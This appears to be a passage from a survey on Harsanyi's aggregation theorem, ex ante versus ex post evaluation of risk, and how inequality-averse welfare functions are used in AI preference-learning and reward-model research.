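The running example shows how these premises conflict with inequality aversion. A fair coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each person an expected utility of 5, so society must rank it equal to a guaranteed (5, 5). By symmetry, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good, and under expected utility theory a gamble between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either. So (9, 1) is as good as (5, 5), and better than (4, 4). With any positive alpha, the welfare function ranks (5, 5) above (9, 1), which violates one of the premises.

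Harsanyi used only the indifference half of the unanimity premise, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* explains how an AI system with preferences of its own where everyone else is indifferent can end up acting against a preference everyone shares. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought harder.) Suppose the system strongly favours X over Y although everyone is indifferent between them, and everyone prefers C to D. The system must choose between a gamble that almost certainly gives X and otherwise D, and one that almost certainly gives Y and otherwise C. Everyone prefers the second gamble, but if the chance of C or D is small enough, the system picks the first.

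The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Symmetry makes them equal, because 9a_1 + a_2 equals a_1 + 9a_2 only if a_1 = a_2. But this assumes that a utility of 9 means the same for both people, and expected utility theory can't establish that, since it gives each person a separate scale. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that without some outside standard of comparison, Harsanyi has shown only that the total must be some weighted sum. Harsanyi thought extended preferences could supply that standard.

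### Before and after the coin lands

Anyone using an inequality-averse rule has to choose whether to apply it to people's prospects or to what they end up with. *Ex ante* evaluation calculates each person's expected utility first, then applies the welfare function to the results. *Ex post* evaluation applies the function to each possible outcome, then averages the results. The table compares the two for a welfare function that adds up the square roots of people's utilities, which corresponds to alpha = 0.5.

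| Option | Each person's expected utility | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 5 | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Certain (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The coin is better ex ante, because it scores 2√5, or about 4.47. The certain option is better ex post, because the coin scores √9 + √1 = 4 whichever way it lands. The plain sum gives the coin 10 and the certain option 9 under either method.

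Ex post evaluation violates unanimity because society rejects the coin even though both people expect more from it. Ex ante evaluation satisfies unanimity but violates expected utility theory for society. It gives the coin a score of 4.47, but each possible result scores 4, so under expected utility theory the coin would score their average, which is also 4.

The two methods disagree whenever the certain option gives each person between 4 and 5. The lower end is the equally distributed equivalent of (9, 1), which falls as alpha rises, so the range widens to between 3 and 5 at alpha = 1 and between 1.8 and 5 at alpha = 2.

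A planner who uses ex ante evaluation may also want to change the plan after the coin has landed. If the result is (9, 1), the score is 4, and tossing again would raise it to 4.47, so a planner who recalculated after each toss would never stop. The economist Mark Machina answered this kind of objection in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself, and she then gives the treat to the winner without tossing again, because the other child has already had a fair chance. This seems right, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on its history, which isn't an input to the welfare function.

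### Whether a fair chance has value

In 1967, Peter Diamond raised the best-known objection to applying the expected utility axioms to society's preferences. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, and getting it is worth 1 to either patient while going without is worth 0. Under the plain sum, giving the kidney to the first patient outright is as good as holding a fair lottery, because the total is 1 in both cases. Diamond, like many people, thought the lottery was better because it gives the second patient a chance.

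Ex ante evaluation is consistent with this judgment but goes much further. At alpha = 0.5, the lottery scores 1.41 and the outright gift scores 1. The lottery would still score higher, at about 1.10, if holding it spoiled the kidney 40 percent of the time and left each patient with a 30 percent chance. At alpha = 1, the outright gift has a product of 0, so any lottery that leaves both patients some chance scores higher, even one that wastes the kidney 99 times out of 100. Few people who like lotteries would accept that much waste. Ex post evaluation ranks the lottery and the gift equally, so it does not support Diamond's view.

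Broome defends Harsanyi by counting unfairness as part of the outcome. If being passed over without a chance lowers the second patient's welfare by 0.2, giving the first patient the kidney outright leads to (1, −0.2), which sums to 0.8. The lottery sums to 1, so it is better, and all of Harsanyi's premises still hold. But this move can protect the axioms from any counterexample, since we can always add a harm to whichever outcome seems worse. It is convincing only where we have an independent reason to believe in the harm. We have one in the kidney case, because patients do resent officials who play favourites.

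### The case for judging outcomes

In 2013, Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defended ex post evaluation by appealing to what someone would choose with full information. Greaves lists this argument among the reasons to doubt that society should respect unanimous preferences between gambles. Suppose someone who cares about inequality must choose between the coin and a certain (4.5, 4.5). If they knew the coin would land heads, they would choose (4.5, 4.5) over (9, 1), and they would also choose it if they knew the coin would land tails. Since they already know what they would choose with full information, they should choose it now.

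Both people want the coin flip, but one of them wouldn't if they knew who would lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve see no reason to defer to a preference that depends on ignorance in this way.

The reply is that people regularly accept such gambles, often sensibly. Suppose 1,000 people each have a utility of 5. A vaccine would raise 999 of them to 6 and leave one, whom nobody can identify beforehand, with 0.02. Everyone's expected utility rises to about 5.99. Ex post evaluation at alpha = 2 rejects the vaccine, because the total of −1/u rises by 33.3 for those who benefit and falls by 49.8 for the one who doesn't. A health authority that followed this rule would deny all 1,000 people something each has good reason to want. Appealing to full information wouldn't do much to justify the refusal either, since an authority that had it would exempt the one person and vaccinate the rest.

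Another odd feature of ordinary ex post evaluation is that it is averse to risk even when everyone always ends up equally well off. A coin flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1) gives both people an expected utility of 5. If we sum the square roots of their utilities, the flip scores (6 + 2)/2 = 4, which is less than the score of about 4.24 for a certain (4.5, 4.5). In 2010 Fleurbaey proposed averaging the equally distributed equivalents of the outcomes instead. These are 9 and 1 here, so the flip scores 5 and ranks above a certain (4.5, 4.5). A coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) still ranks below a certain (4.5, 4.5), because its equally distributed equivalent is 4 either way.

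This version respects unanimity when everyone shares the same fate, which removes the least attractive implication of the ex post view, but it violates separability. If we add a third person whose utility is the same under both options and above about 17, the ranking reverses and the certain option beats the shared gamble, although nothing has changed for the two people the choice affects.

### Whether expected-utility numbers measure welfare

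Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The theorem adds up numbers that represent people's choices between gambles, and its premises don't establish that these numbers measure welfare, which is what utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose 9, 1 and 4.5 are levels of welfare, and people are cautious, so they choose between gambles by the expected square root of their welfare. The coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each person (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the certain option gives about 2.12, so both people now prefer the certain option. Society can rank options by the sum of these square roots without breaking any of Harsanyi's premises, although alpha is 0.5 measured on the welfare scale. The conflict between ex ante and ex post evaluation also disappears.

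This escape works only if the curve matches people's own caution about risks to their welfare. A planner who wants alpha = 2 because the worse-off have a stronger moral claim can use it only if people happen to be that cautious. If some people are more cautious than others, they need different curves, which the isoelastic family doesn't allow.

Harsanyi dismissed the objection, calling Sen's distinction a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" for people who were really utilitarians. Greaves interprets the dispute as being about what gives a number meaning. On her reading, Sen thought he could grasp differences in welfare by introspection, while Harsanyi may have thought that a quantity has no definite content without a way of measuring it. Greaves rejects both positions but agrees with Harsanyi's conclusion. She argues that the early utilitarians hadn't settled which of several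 possible scales they meant by "well-being". Since there was no independently correct scale, Harsanyi was free to make their theory precise by choosing the scale given by people's preferences between gambles.

Greaves's argument shows that Harsanyi was not confused. It is a weaker reason for prioritarians to change their view, because if the meaning of "well-being" was open, they may define it differently. But it does give anyone who proposes a positive alpha reason to explain what their utility numbers measure.

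The same demand applies to AI developers. Suppose an annotator picks response B over A 73 percent of the time, and C over B equally often. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Harsanyi's theorem applies to these rewards only if the annotator is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. Developers could test this by including such gambles in a survey, but they don't. Aouad and colleagues use Harsanyi to defend average utility, but they define utility by how often people choose one response over another. Their defence therefore needs the further assumption that these utilities also describe people's preferences between gambles.

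People also break the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to evidence that people misjudge high and low probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains, and they argue that even a rational agent need not comply with expected utility theory. Harsanyi was willing to fall back on the preferences people would have with full information and careful thought, but reward models learn from the choices people actually make.

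### Two views from behind the veil

In 1953 Harsanyi had argued for the average in another way. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each person in a society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Because the chances are equal, an observer who follows expected utility theory gives everyone's utility equal weight and ranks societies by average utility. They therefore prefer (9, 1), which averages 5, to (4, 4), which averages 4. According to a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi thought this needed no "additional ethical postulates".

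John Rawls also placed people behind a veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but concluded that they would protect the worst position. He thought they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to who they might turn out to be, and would have to live permanently with a result that might be intolerable. Greaves describes this rule, maximin, as a highly non-standard theory of choice, and it does lead to strange choices when applied to utilities. An observer who followed it would turn down (9, 1) for (1.2, 1.1), giving up 7.8 in one position to gain 0.1 in the other. Rawls's argument is more persuasive when the worst position is slavery or starvation than when it is a slightly unhelpful chatbot answer.

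People's expected-utility numbers already reflect their ordinary caution, for example about losing money, so choosing an alpha between these extremes to represent that caution would count it twice. To get a positive alpha, the observer has to treat the chance of being born as someone else differently from the chances that person faces in life. In 2010 the economist Simon Grant and colleagues developed a theory of this kind, in which the observer applies a concave function to each person's expected utility.

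*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to measure inequality of opportunity. It groups people by circumstances such as parental income, calculates the expected utility of each group's income distribution, and combines the groups with the Kolm-Pollak formula, weighted by group size. Suppose a society has equal numbers of people with rich parents and people with poor parents, and 20 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second end up on a low income. A society where the figure is 30 percent in both groups has just as many people on low incomes but scores higher. Ex post evaluation of incomes alone would score the two societies equally. The ex ante approach is most plausible here, because the luck that remains within each group seems fairer than the luck of having rich parents.

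### Random outputs from a learned policy

A language model usually draws each response at random from a probability distribution, and developers don't know which prompts it will receive. Its training objective therefore has to treat chance in one way or the other. Zhong and colleagues take the ex ante approach. They calculate each party's expected reward, averaging over prompts and responses, and apply the welfare function to those averages:

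W(E[R_1], …, E[R_M]).

The ex post approach scores each output separately and then averages the scores, giving E[W(R_1, …, R_M)]. Where Zhong and colleagues use these functions, they consider only policies that always give the same response to the same prompt, so the only randomness is in the prompt.

Suppose half of all prompts are about tax and half are about health, and for every prompt the model can choose a response worth (9, 1), (1, 9) or (4.5, 4.5) to two parties. Ex ante Nash welfare multiplies the parties' expected rewards. If the model favours the first party on tax and the second on health, each party's expected reward is 5 and the product is 25, compared with 20.25 if it always compromises. If developers instead score each output separately, a one-sided response scores 9 and the compromise scores 20.25, so the model compromises every time.

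Which policy is fairer depends on how people use the system. Someone who asks many questions of both kinds will average about 5 under the one-sided policy and has little reason to complain. But if each person asks only one question, half the members of each party get 9 and the other half get 1, even though the average is still 5.

The choice also determines whether a coin toss between A and C is as good as the compromise B in the example with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Under ex ante Nash welfare, the toss and B tie because the product of expected rewards is 1/4 for both. If each output is scored separately, the toss always scores 0, while B still scores 1/4.

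Hall and colleagues give a similar example for automated control systems. One of two agents can do a task at a cost of 10, or they can split it at a cost of 8 each. The aim is to keep the larger of the two agents' costs low. Tossing a coin to decide who does the task gives each agent an expected cost of 5, which is lower than 8. But whoever loses the toss bears a cost of 10, so ex post evaluation favors splitting the task.

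They also simulated a week of bus services in which an operator assigns spare buses to a city and a suburb, aiming to help whichever gains less. The ex ante versions nearly equalised the two areas in a typical week but left a large gap when city demand was high every day. An ex post version that tracked what each area had received, and compensated during the week, made the gap much smaller. This is an advantage when a system runs only once or when bad luck can last.

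Scoring each output separately is easier than ex ante evaluation. Each response has a fixed welfare score, which developers can use as an ordinary reward in standard training methods. With ex ante evaluation, the best answer to a tax question depends on how the model answers health questions, which standard methods can't easily handle. Only the plain sum removes the need to choose between the two approaches, because averaging over outputs and adding across people give the same result in either order.

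### When people disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's argument assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose instead that one person is 90 percent sure a coin will land heads and another is 90 percent sure it will land tails. A gamble gives them utilities of (9, 1) on heads and (1, 9) on tails, and the alternative is a certain (6, 6). Each person expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 from the gamble, so both prefer it. But the gamble's total is 10 however the coin lands, compared with 12 for the certain option, so the plain sum ranks the gamble lower whatever odds society uses.

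So when people's beliefs differ, even a utilitarian has to give up a premise. Peitler and Schlag cite work from the 1990s in which Philippe Mongin proved in general that society can't always respect unanimity and also maximise expected utility with beliefs of its own. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious, because the two people want the same gamble for incompatible reasons. With Claude d'Aspremont, he argued that people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

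In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler developed this idea by requiring society to respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. This again implies a weighted sum of utilities, along with a weighted average of people's beliefs. Harsanyi's case against a positive alpha therefore still holds when people disagree about facts, provided that society may overrule agreements like the one about the coin.

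Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell examined the opposite choice in 2017. They proved that if an AI system serves several people with different beliefs, and no other policy would look better to all of them in advance, the system can't keep their weights fixed. It has to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the system has since observed. In the example, heads multiplies the first person's weight by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1. The system then values (9, 1) at 8.2 and (6, 6) at 6, so it honors the bet. If the two disagree in the same way about five independent events and the first person is right every time, that person ends up with 59,049 times the weight of the other.

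People who could each build their own system might insist on such terms before agreeing to share one, because each expects to gain from them. But the terms take influence away from people who predict badly. Some may predict badly because they have little education or poor access to information, and they may also be among the worst-off. Developers can prevent this by fixing the weights and using the system's own estimate of the odds, but they would then have to reject some policies that everyone would have chosen beforehand.

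## How AI training schemes have used these functions

Researchers who build inequality-averse welfare functions into AI systems first estimate a utility for each person or group, usually from comparisons or ratings. They then change the model's parameters, its choice of response or its training data so that total welfare rises. For small changes, the calculation is the same in every case. If θ is a number that developers can adjust and u_i is person i's utility, the isoelastic function gives

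dW/dθ = Σ u_i^(−α) × du_i/dθ.

Each person's gain or loss counts in proportion to their social weight, u^(−α). Training raises the parameter θ when the weighted total is positive and lowers it when negative. A language model has billions of parameters, and the formula applies to each.

Suppose two people start with utilities of 9 and 1, and each unit added to θ raises the first person's utility by 3 and lowers the second person's by 1. The table shows where training ends if these rates stay constant and neither utility can fall below 0.

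| Alpha | Weights on the two people at the start | Slope of welfare at the start | Utilities at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | (12, 0) |
| 0.5 | 1/3 and 1 | 0 | (9, 1) |
| 1 | 1/9 and 1 | −0.67 | (6, 2) |
| 2 | 1/81 and 1 | −0.96 | about (4.4, 2.5) |
| no upper limit | 0 and 1 | −1 | (3, 3) |

At alpha = 1 with a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers θ by about 0.067. The utilities become (8.8, 1.07), and their product rises from 9 to about 9.4. The second person's weight falls as their utility rises, in this step from 1 to 0.94. At alpha = 6, the second person would start with more than 530,000 times the first person's weight, so an error in estimating their utility could misdirect all of training.

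### Choosing among finished statements

In 2022 Bakker and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, built a system that writes statements a divided group might accept. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain, mostly in groups of four or five, and each participant wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model then used each participant's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate, and the system selected the candidate with the highest predicted welfare.

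Only this last step, called reranking, uses the welfare function, so the researchers could change alpha without retraining anything. Because they wanted the finished system to work anywhere between the utilitarian rule and maximin, they drew alpha at random while collecting training data, using a log-normal distribution, which produces only positive numbers and occasionally very large ones. For each set of opinions, they showed participants two candidates, each ranked first under a different alpha.

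The main evaluation used the utilitarian version. Participants preferred its statements by a small margin to those of the same model without reranking, and by a wide margin to those of a model that had only received instructions. On questions that divided a group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with its statement 41 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent without reranking. The statements also reflected the particular group. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

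A separate experiment compared reranking statements by the average, the product and the minimum of predicted agreement. For each group, the researchers calculated the same three measures from participants' actual ratings. No version did best on its own measure, as each should have if the choice of welfare function mattered. The only comparison that differed reliably from chance was in the opposite direction, with statements chosen for the highest predicted average receiving a higher actual minimum rating than those chosen for the highest predicted minimum.

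Bakker and colleagues suggest that utilitarian reranking already helps dissenters. In the main evaluation, it raised the lowest rating in a group as well as the average, so the three welfare functions may rank similar statements highest. The researchers accept that their results don't show that changing the welfare function changes the system's behaviour.

Their explanation accounts for the lack of a difference but not for the reversal. Prediction error could explain both. A minimum depends on a single prediction, so errors don't cancel out as they do in an average. Suppose five people agree equally with a statement and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the predicted average then has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the error in the predicted minimum about 0.67. Choosing the statement with the highest predicted minimum out of 16 therefore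 favors statements with upward errors more than choosing the one with the highest predicted average does.

Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that utilities are comparable between participants. But they trained their reward model only on pairs of statements rated by the same person, which left the zero of each person's utility scale arbitrary. The maximin version may therefore have prioritized a participant who wasn't the worst off.

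### Training one policy for several groups

Training the policy can change which responses a model writes, whereas reranking only selects among those it already produces. But training also tends to favor responses whose rewards are overestimated. Zhong and colleagues designed an algorithm to limit this problem when developers know which party made each comparison.

1. Fit all the parties' reward models together. Each party has its own weights on d features of a response, but the algorithm assumes that these weights combine a small number, r, of patterns that all parties share.
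2. Around each party's estimated weights, mark out a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are still plausible given the data.
3. Score each policy by its welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets, and choose the policy with the highest score.

For example, suppose policy X has estimated utilities of (5, 5), each uncertain by 0.5, and policy Y has estimated utilities of (7, 5), each uncertain by 3. Y has the higher Nash welfare on the estimates, at 7 × 5 = 35 to X's 5 × 5 = 25. On the pessimistic figures, which subtract the uncertainty from each estimate, X has the higher Nash welfare, at 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 to Y's 4 × 2 = 8.

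Zhong and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best achievable by no more than a constant times

C* √[(r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here M is the number of parties and n is the number of comparisons from each. C* is larger when the data contain less information about the responses the best policy would give. Collecting four times as many comparisons from every party roughly halves the bound. With 1,000 features, three shared patterns, 1,000 parties and δ = 0.05, the sum in brackets is about 81. Learning one party's rewards alone would raise it to about 1,000. But the theorem requires n to be much larger than d, so even with shared patterns it gives no guarantee for a party that supplies only a few comparisons.

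The same bound holds for the utilitarian rule, Nash welfare and maximin. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice among them mainly affects the system's goal, not how hard the rewards are to learn. This holds for the rate at which error shrinks with more data, but the bound omits constants that can differ between the rules. If two parties have utilities of 9 and 1, overestimating the second party's utility by 0.1 raises the average by 0.05, the minimum by 0.1 and the geometric mean (their measure of Nash welfare) by about 0.15. The constant C_0 that they add to every reward limits such errors for Nash welfare by keeping utilities away from zero.

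Zhong and colleagues also proved that the Nash policy is close to Pareto efficient. No other policy of the kind they consider could raise one party's utility by more than a small fraction without lowering another's, although this guarantee weakens as the number of parties grows. Some parties may have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no utilities can represent, so alpha can't be applied. For these cases, they average the parties' pairwise preferences and look for a random mix of responses that no alternative beats on average.

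In a simulation with 24 artificial parties in three clusters, the algorithm came closer to the best Nash welfare than either pooling everyone's comparisons or fitting each party separately. With more data, the separate models narrowed the gap, but pooling still fell well short. The Nash policy also achieved higher average and minimum welfare than pooling. These results are good evidence for keeping the parties' preferences separate, but they provide little evidence about alpha because the simulation compared Nash welfare with pooling, not different values of alpha.

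Developers often don't know who belongs to which group. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which infers the groups from the data. It learns a mixture of reward models, one for each group, and trains the policy for the group with the lowest reward. In the example at the start of the section, it would lower θ until both people had 3.

Kleine Buening and colleagues later showed that one labeller can gain by lying under this approach and leave the true minimum lower. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that, after reward learning, the usual penalty for diverging from the original model can cause "preference collapse", in which the trained model nearly ignores minority preferences even when information about the rewards is available. This problem applies to RLHF in general, so a fairer objective alone doesn't remove it. Maximin also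 gives all its weight to one group, and if that group is small, its reward model will usually be trained on the least data. The number of inferred groups matters too, because splitting a group can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Park and colleagues use the Kolm-Pollak function instead. Their six axioms are the same as those behind the isoelastic function, except that they replace homotheticity with the requirement that adding the same constant to everyone's rewards must not change how outcomes are ranked. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, they evaluate welfare ex post, combining people's rewards for each response into one number and then averaging over responses.

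Park and colleagues give two versions of this figure, the equally distributed equivalent and one that omits the final logarithm. They treat the two as interchangeable because one is an increasing function of the other. This is correct if training simply picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt, but if training also penalises divergence from the original model, the size of the gap between scores matters too. With kappa at 0.2 in both versions, (4, 4) beats (9, 1) by about 0.45 in the first and 0.21 in the second, so training on the second would push less than half as hard towards the (4, 4) response.

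Park and colleagues also consider labellers who report a probability for each answer instead of picking one. Suppose one labeller gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while all the others give 0.2 and 0.8. In the maximin limit, the method takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the first labeller instead claims 13/15 and 2/15, the result becomes exactly the 0.6 and 0.4 they wanted, however many others disagree. To prevent this, Park and colleagues propose charging each labeller for the harm that their report does to the others, which makes honesty the best strategy. It is less clear how a company would charge its annotators, though it could perhaps adjust their pay.

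Neither scheme determines which parameter value to use. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, point out that with a nonlinear welfare function, developers normally have to retrain the model for each value they try. Their method breaks the problem into a series of problems that each involve only a weighted sum. A nearly training-free version combines policies already trained for the separate objectives.

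Shapira and colleagues also describe building a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every rule in a wide range. Suppose the available policies give (9, 1), (7, 2.5) and (4, 4). If a developer keeps only the last two, then for any alpha, at least one of them has an equally distributed equivalent within 5 percent of the best. People can then choose between two policies without first agreeing on a value of alpha.

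### Buying feedback for people whom the data represent badly

The schemes so far apply the welfare function to rewards, but Ding and colleagues apply it to how accurately the training data represent each person. They start with an AI model that predicts which of two responses each person would prefer. Developers can afford to replace only some of these predictions with real answers, so they must choose whose answers to buy.

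A person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for their preferences, and a purchased label counts as having no error. Unlike learned rewards, these utilities are therefore all on the same scale, with a meaningful zero. But they don't measure wellbeing, since a model could predict someone's preferences perfectly and still serve that person badly.

The welfare gain from buying one answer is approximately

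(expected rise in the person's utility) × w × (U + 0.5)^(−α),

where U is the person's current utility and w is a fixed weight that developers can raise for a group they want to favour. Nobody knows the errors in advance, so Ding and colleagues estimate them by comparing the guesses with those of three other AI models. Their algorithm buys the answer with the largest estimated gain, updates that person's utility, and repeats until the budget runs out.

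Suppose one answer would add 0.02 to the utility of someone whose utility is 0.9, and another would add 0.01 for someone at 0.6. A utilitarian would choose the first. At alpha = 6, the second person has 4.25 times the first person's weight, so the second answer scores higher. It would still score higher, at 0.0425 to 0.04, if the first person belonged to a favoured group with double weight.

This greedy method finds the best set of purchases for the estimated objective. Each answer adds a fixed amount to one person's utility and doesn't change what answers add for anyone else. The algorithm buys each person's most useful answers first, and the concave function makes later gains count for less. An early purchase therefore never rules out a better combination later.

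The experiments used personas, which are written profiles of imagined users, and the "human" answers were labels from a synthetic dataset. Ding and colleagues compared two main settings, written (1, 1) and (2, −5). The first number is the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the personas relative to everyone else. The second is the exponent in their welfare function, so 1 means alpha = 0 and −5 means alpha = 6. The budget covered 20 percent of the comparisons.

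Moving from (1, 1) to (2, −5) raised the favoured group's utility by about 4 percentage points and lowered the average by 0.1 to 0.2 points. In three of the four main datasets, it also slightly lowered the utility of the worst-represented tenth, even though (2, −5) is meant to be averse to inequality. The two changes worked against each other, because doubling the favoured group's weight on its own sent more than a third of the budget to that group and away from people with worse data.

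Increasing alpha alone, from 0 to 6, raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. When the favoured group already had double weight, the same increase raised that utility by 1.16 to 1.54 points, because the favoured group no longer took up so much of the budget. Ding and colleagues proved that, with a high enough alpha, the objectives with and without fixed weights lead to the same purchases, provided that only one set of purchases achieves the highest possible minimum.

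Alpha had little effect on its own because the personas' utilities were almost equal to begin with. In the dataset of African personas, average utility was about 0.82 before any purchases, and the worst-represented tenth averaged 0.77. Once 0.5 is added to each utility, even an exponent as high as alpha = 6 gives someone at 0.77 only about 25 percent more weight than someone at 0.82.

Ding and colleagues then trained models on the resulting data and compared them with a model trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true labels. In the (2, −5) setting, buying 20 percent of the labels recovered 75 to 86 percent of the difference in average accuracy between those two models, while the best rival method recovered 50 to 59 percent. In a small test with 13 human raters, the new method's responses ranked about as well on average as those of the fully labelled model, although the latter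 ranked first more often.

These gains came mostly from finding which guesses were wrong. Across four combinations of alpha and group weight, each measure of the trained models' accuracy for the original personas varied by at most 0.13 points. The method beat buying labels at random by at least 0.37 points on the same measures. So the welfare function shifted who benefited in the training data, but much of that shift did not carry over to the trained models.

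### Auditing reward models

Inequality measures can also show whom an existing reward model serves badly. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) calculates how accurately a model predicts each user's choices and then measures how unequal these accuracies are. Its measures include the Atkinson index, the Gini coefficient and the Kuznets ratio, which compares the top fifth of users with the bottom fifth.

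One audit covered PickScore, a model trained to predict which of two AI-generated images people prefer. Among users from the training data with more than 20 test comparisons, its accuracy averaged 65 percent. Accuracy was much lower for some users than for others, although the Gini coefficient of 0.08 alone would suggest fairly equal treatment. The top fifth of users had 2.4 times the accuracy of the bottom fifth, and the Atkinson index in the maximin limit was 0.95. In that limit, the index is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest accuracy to the average, so accuracy for the worst-served user was only about a twentieth of the average.

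The limiting index is unreliable when users have few test comparisons. It was 1 with all users included because the model got every comparison wrong for at least one person. A model that is right 60 percent of the time has about a 6 percent chance of getting all three comparisons wrong for a user who has only three. A moderate alpha would give a more stable measure.

Audits also need to distinguish accuracy from error. For a dataset of joke ratings, Gowaikar and colleagues put each user's prediction error into the same Atkinson formula. The best-served user then has the lowest value, so a higher alpha gives more weight to the best-served users instead of the worst-served. Cousins's warning about applying welfare functions to losses covers this case.

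The joke ratings also illustrate levelling down. One way of rescaling them cut the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10 but raised average error from about 0.27 to 0.89. These errors are only roughly comparable because rescaling changes their units. Still, a developer who looked only at inequality might choose a model that is worse for almost everyone. The equally distributed equivalent avoids this because it combines the average with the inequality.

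Many developers couldn't run such an audit because several widely used preference datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, don't record which person made each choice. They also can't use these datasets to fit a separate reward model to each person.

### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham apply the isoelastic function to people's power, and they are unusual in deriving alpha from a stated ethical aim. Their AI system estimates the probability that a person would reach each goal they might have, without trying to learn what anyone wants. It then squares each probability and adds up the results to get X. Squaring favours options that people can rely on. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has X = 4 × (1/2)²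 = 1.

The objective sums −1/X over people, so alpha is 2. This stops the system from taking away one person's last binary choice to benefit another person who already has at least one. This protection requires an alpha of at least 2. For any alpha above 1, each person contributes −X^(1−α), up to a constant factor.

1. Taking someone from two options to one changes their term from −2^(1−α) to −1, a loss of 1 − 2^(1−α).
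2. Another person who starts with two options contributes −2^(1−α). As their options increase without limit, their term approaches 0, so their gain is always less than 2^(1−α). Someone who starts with more than two options has even less to gain.
3. The loss outweighs every possible gain if 1 − 2^(1−α) is at least 2^(1−α), which means that 2^(1−α) is at most 1/2. This is true when alpha is 2 or more.

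The trade becomes possible at lower values of alpha. With alpha = 1.5, the loss is worthwhile if the other person goes from two options to six. With alpha = 1, it is worthwhile if they end up with more than four.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proves that this protection of a person's last choice holds against gains to at most 2^(α−1) − 1 others who start with one binary choice each, which is one person at alpha = 2 and three at alpha = 3. Protecting the last choice against gains to a million others would require an alpha of about 21. Only the maximin limit protects it against gains to any number of people, so a finite alpha can't represent an absolute right.

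The 2026 paper also derives the form of the function from axioms. One axiom, similar to homotheticity, requires the ranking to stay the same if everyone's chances of reaching their goals shrink by the same factor. Another requires that adding an infinitely powerful person leave the total unchanged. That person's term must then be zero, which excludes every alpha of 1 or less. The axioms don't determine which value above 1 to use.

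Heitzig and Potham measure power in bits, the base-2 logarithm of X. On that scale, the same objective is a Kolm-Pollak function, with kappa of about 0.69 when alpha is 2. So choosing between the two families sometimes only means choosing which units to use.

This approach avoids comparing learned preferences, but it needs a list of possible goals and counts them all equally. A choice between two desserts adds as much to someone's measured power as a choice between two careers. Listing ten brands of tea as separate goals could make a person look much freer than listing tea once. Whoever writes the list can therefore change who seems to be losing their last choice.

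Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. Only one human was present, so the test couldn't show how the system would trade one person's power against another's.

### Whether changing alpha changed behaviour

The schemes differ more in what they count as utility than in their mathematics.

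| Scheme | What counts as utility | Alpha and the reason for it | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Predicted agreement with a statement | 0, 1 and the maximin limit, to cover the whole range | No reliable difference in people's ratings |
| Zhong and colleagues | A party's expected reward | Mainly 1, as a balance between the total and the worst-off | Same error bound for 0, 1 and the maximin limit; simulation compared Nash welfare with pooling |
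| MaxMin-RLHF | An inferred group's expected reward | Maximin limit, to protect the worst-off group | Fixed by design |
| Park and colleagues | A person's reward for each response | Any kappa; the axioms leave it open | In theory, moves the result from the average towards the minimum |
| Ding and colleagues | Accuracy of the data about a person | 0 and 6, as contrasting settings | Small in the data and smaller in trained models |
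| Heitzig and Potham | Number of goals a person can reliably reach | 2, to protect a last binary choice | Derived mathematically but not tested with several people |

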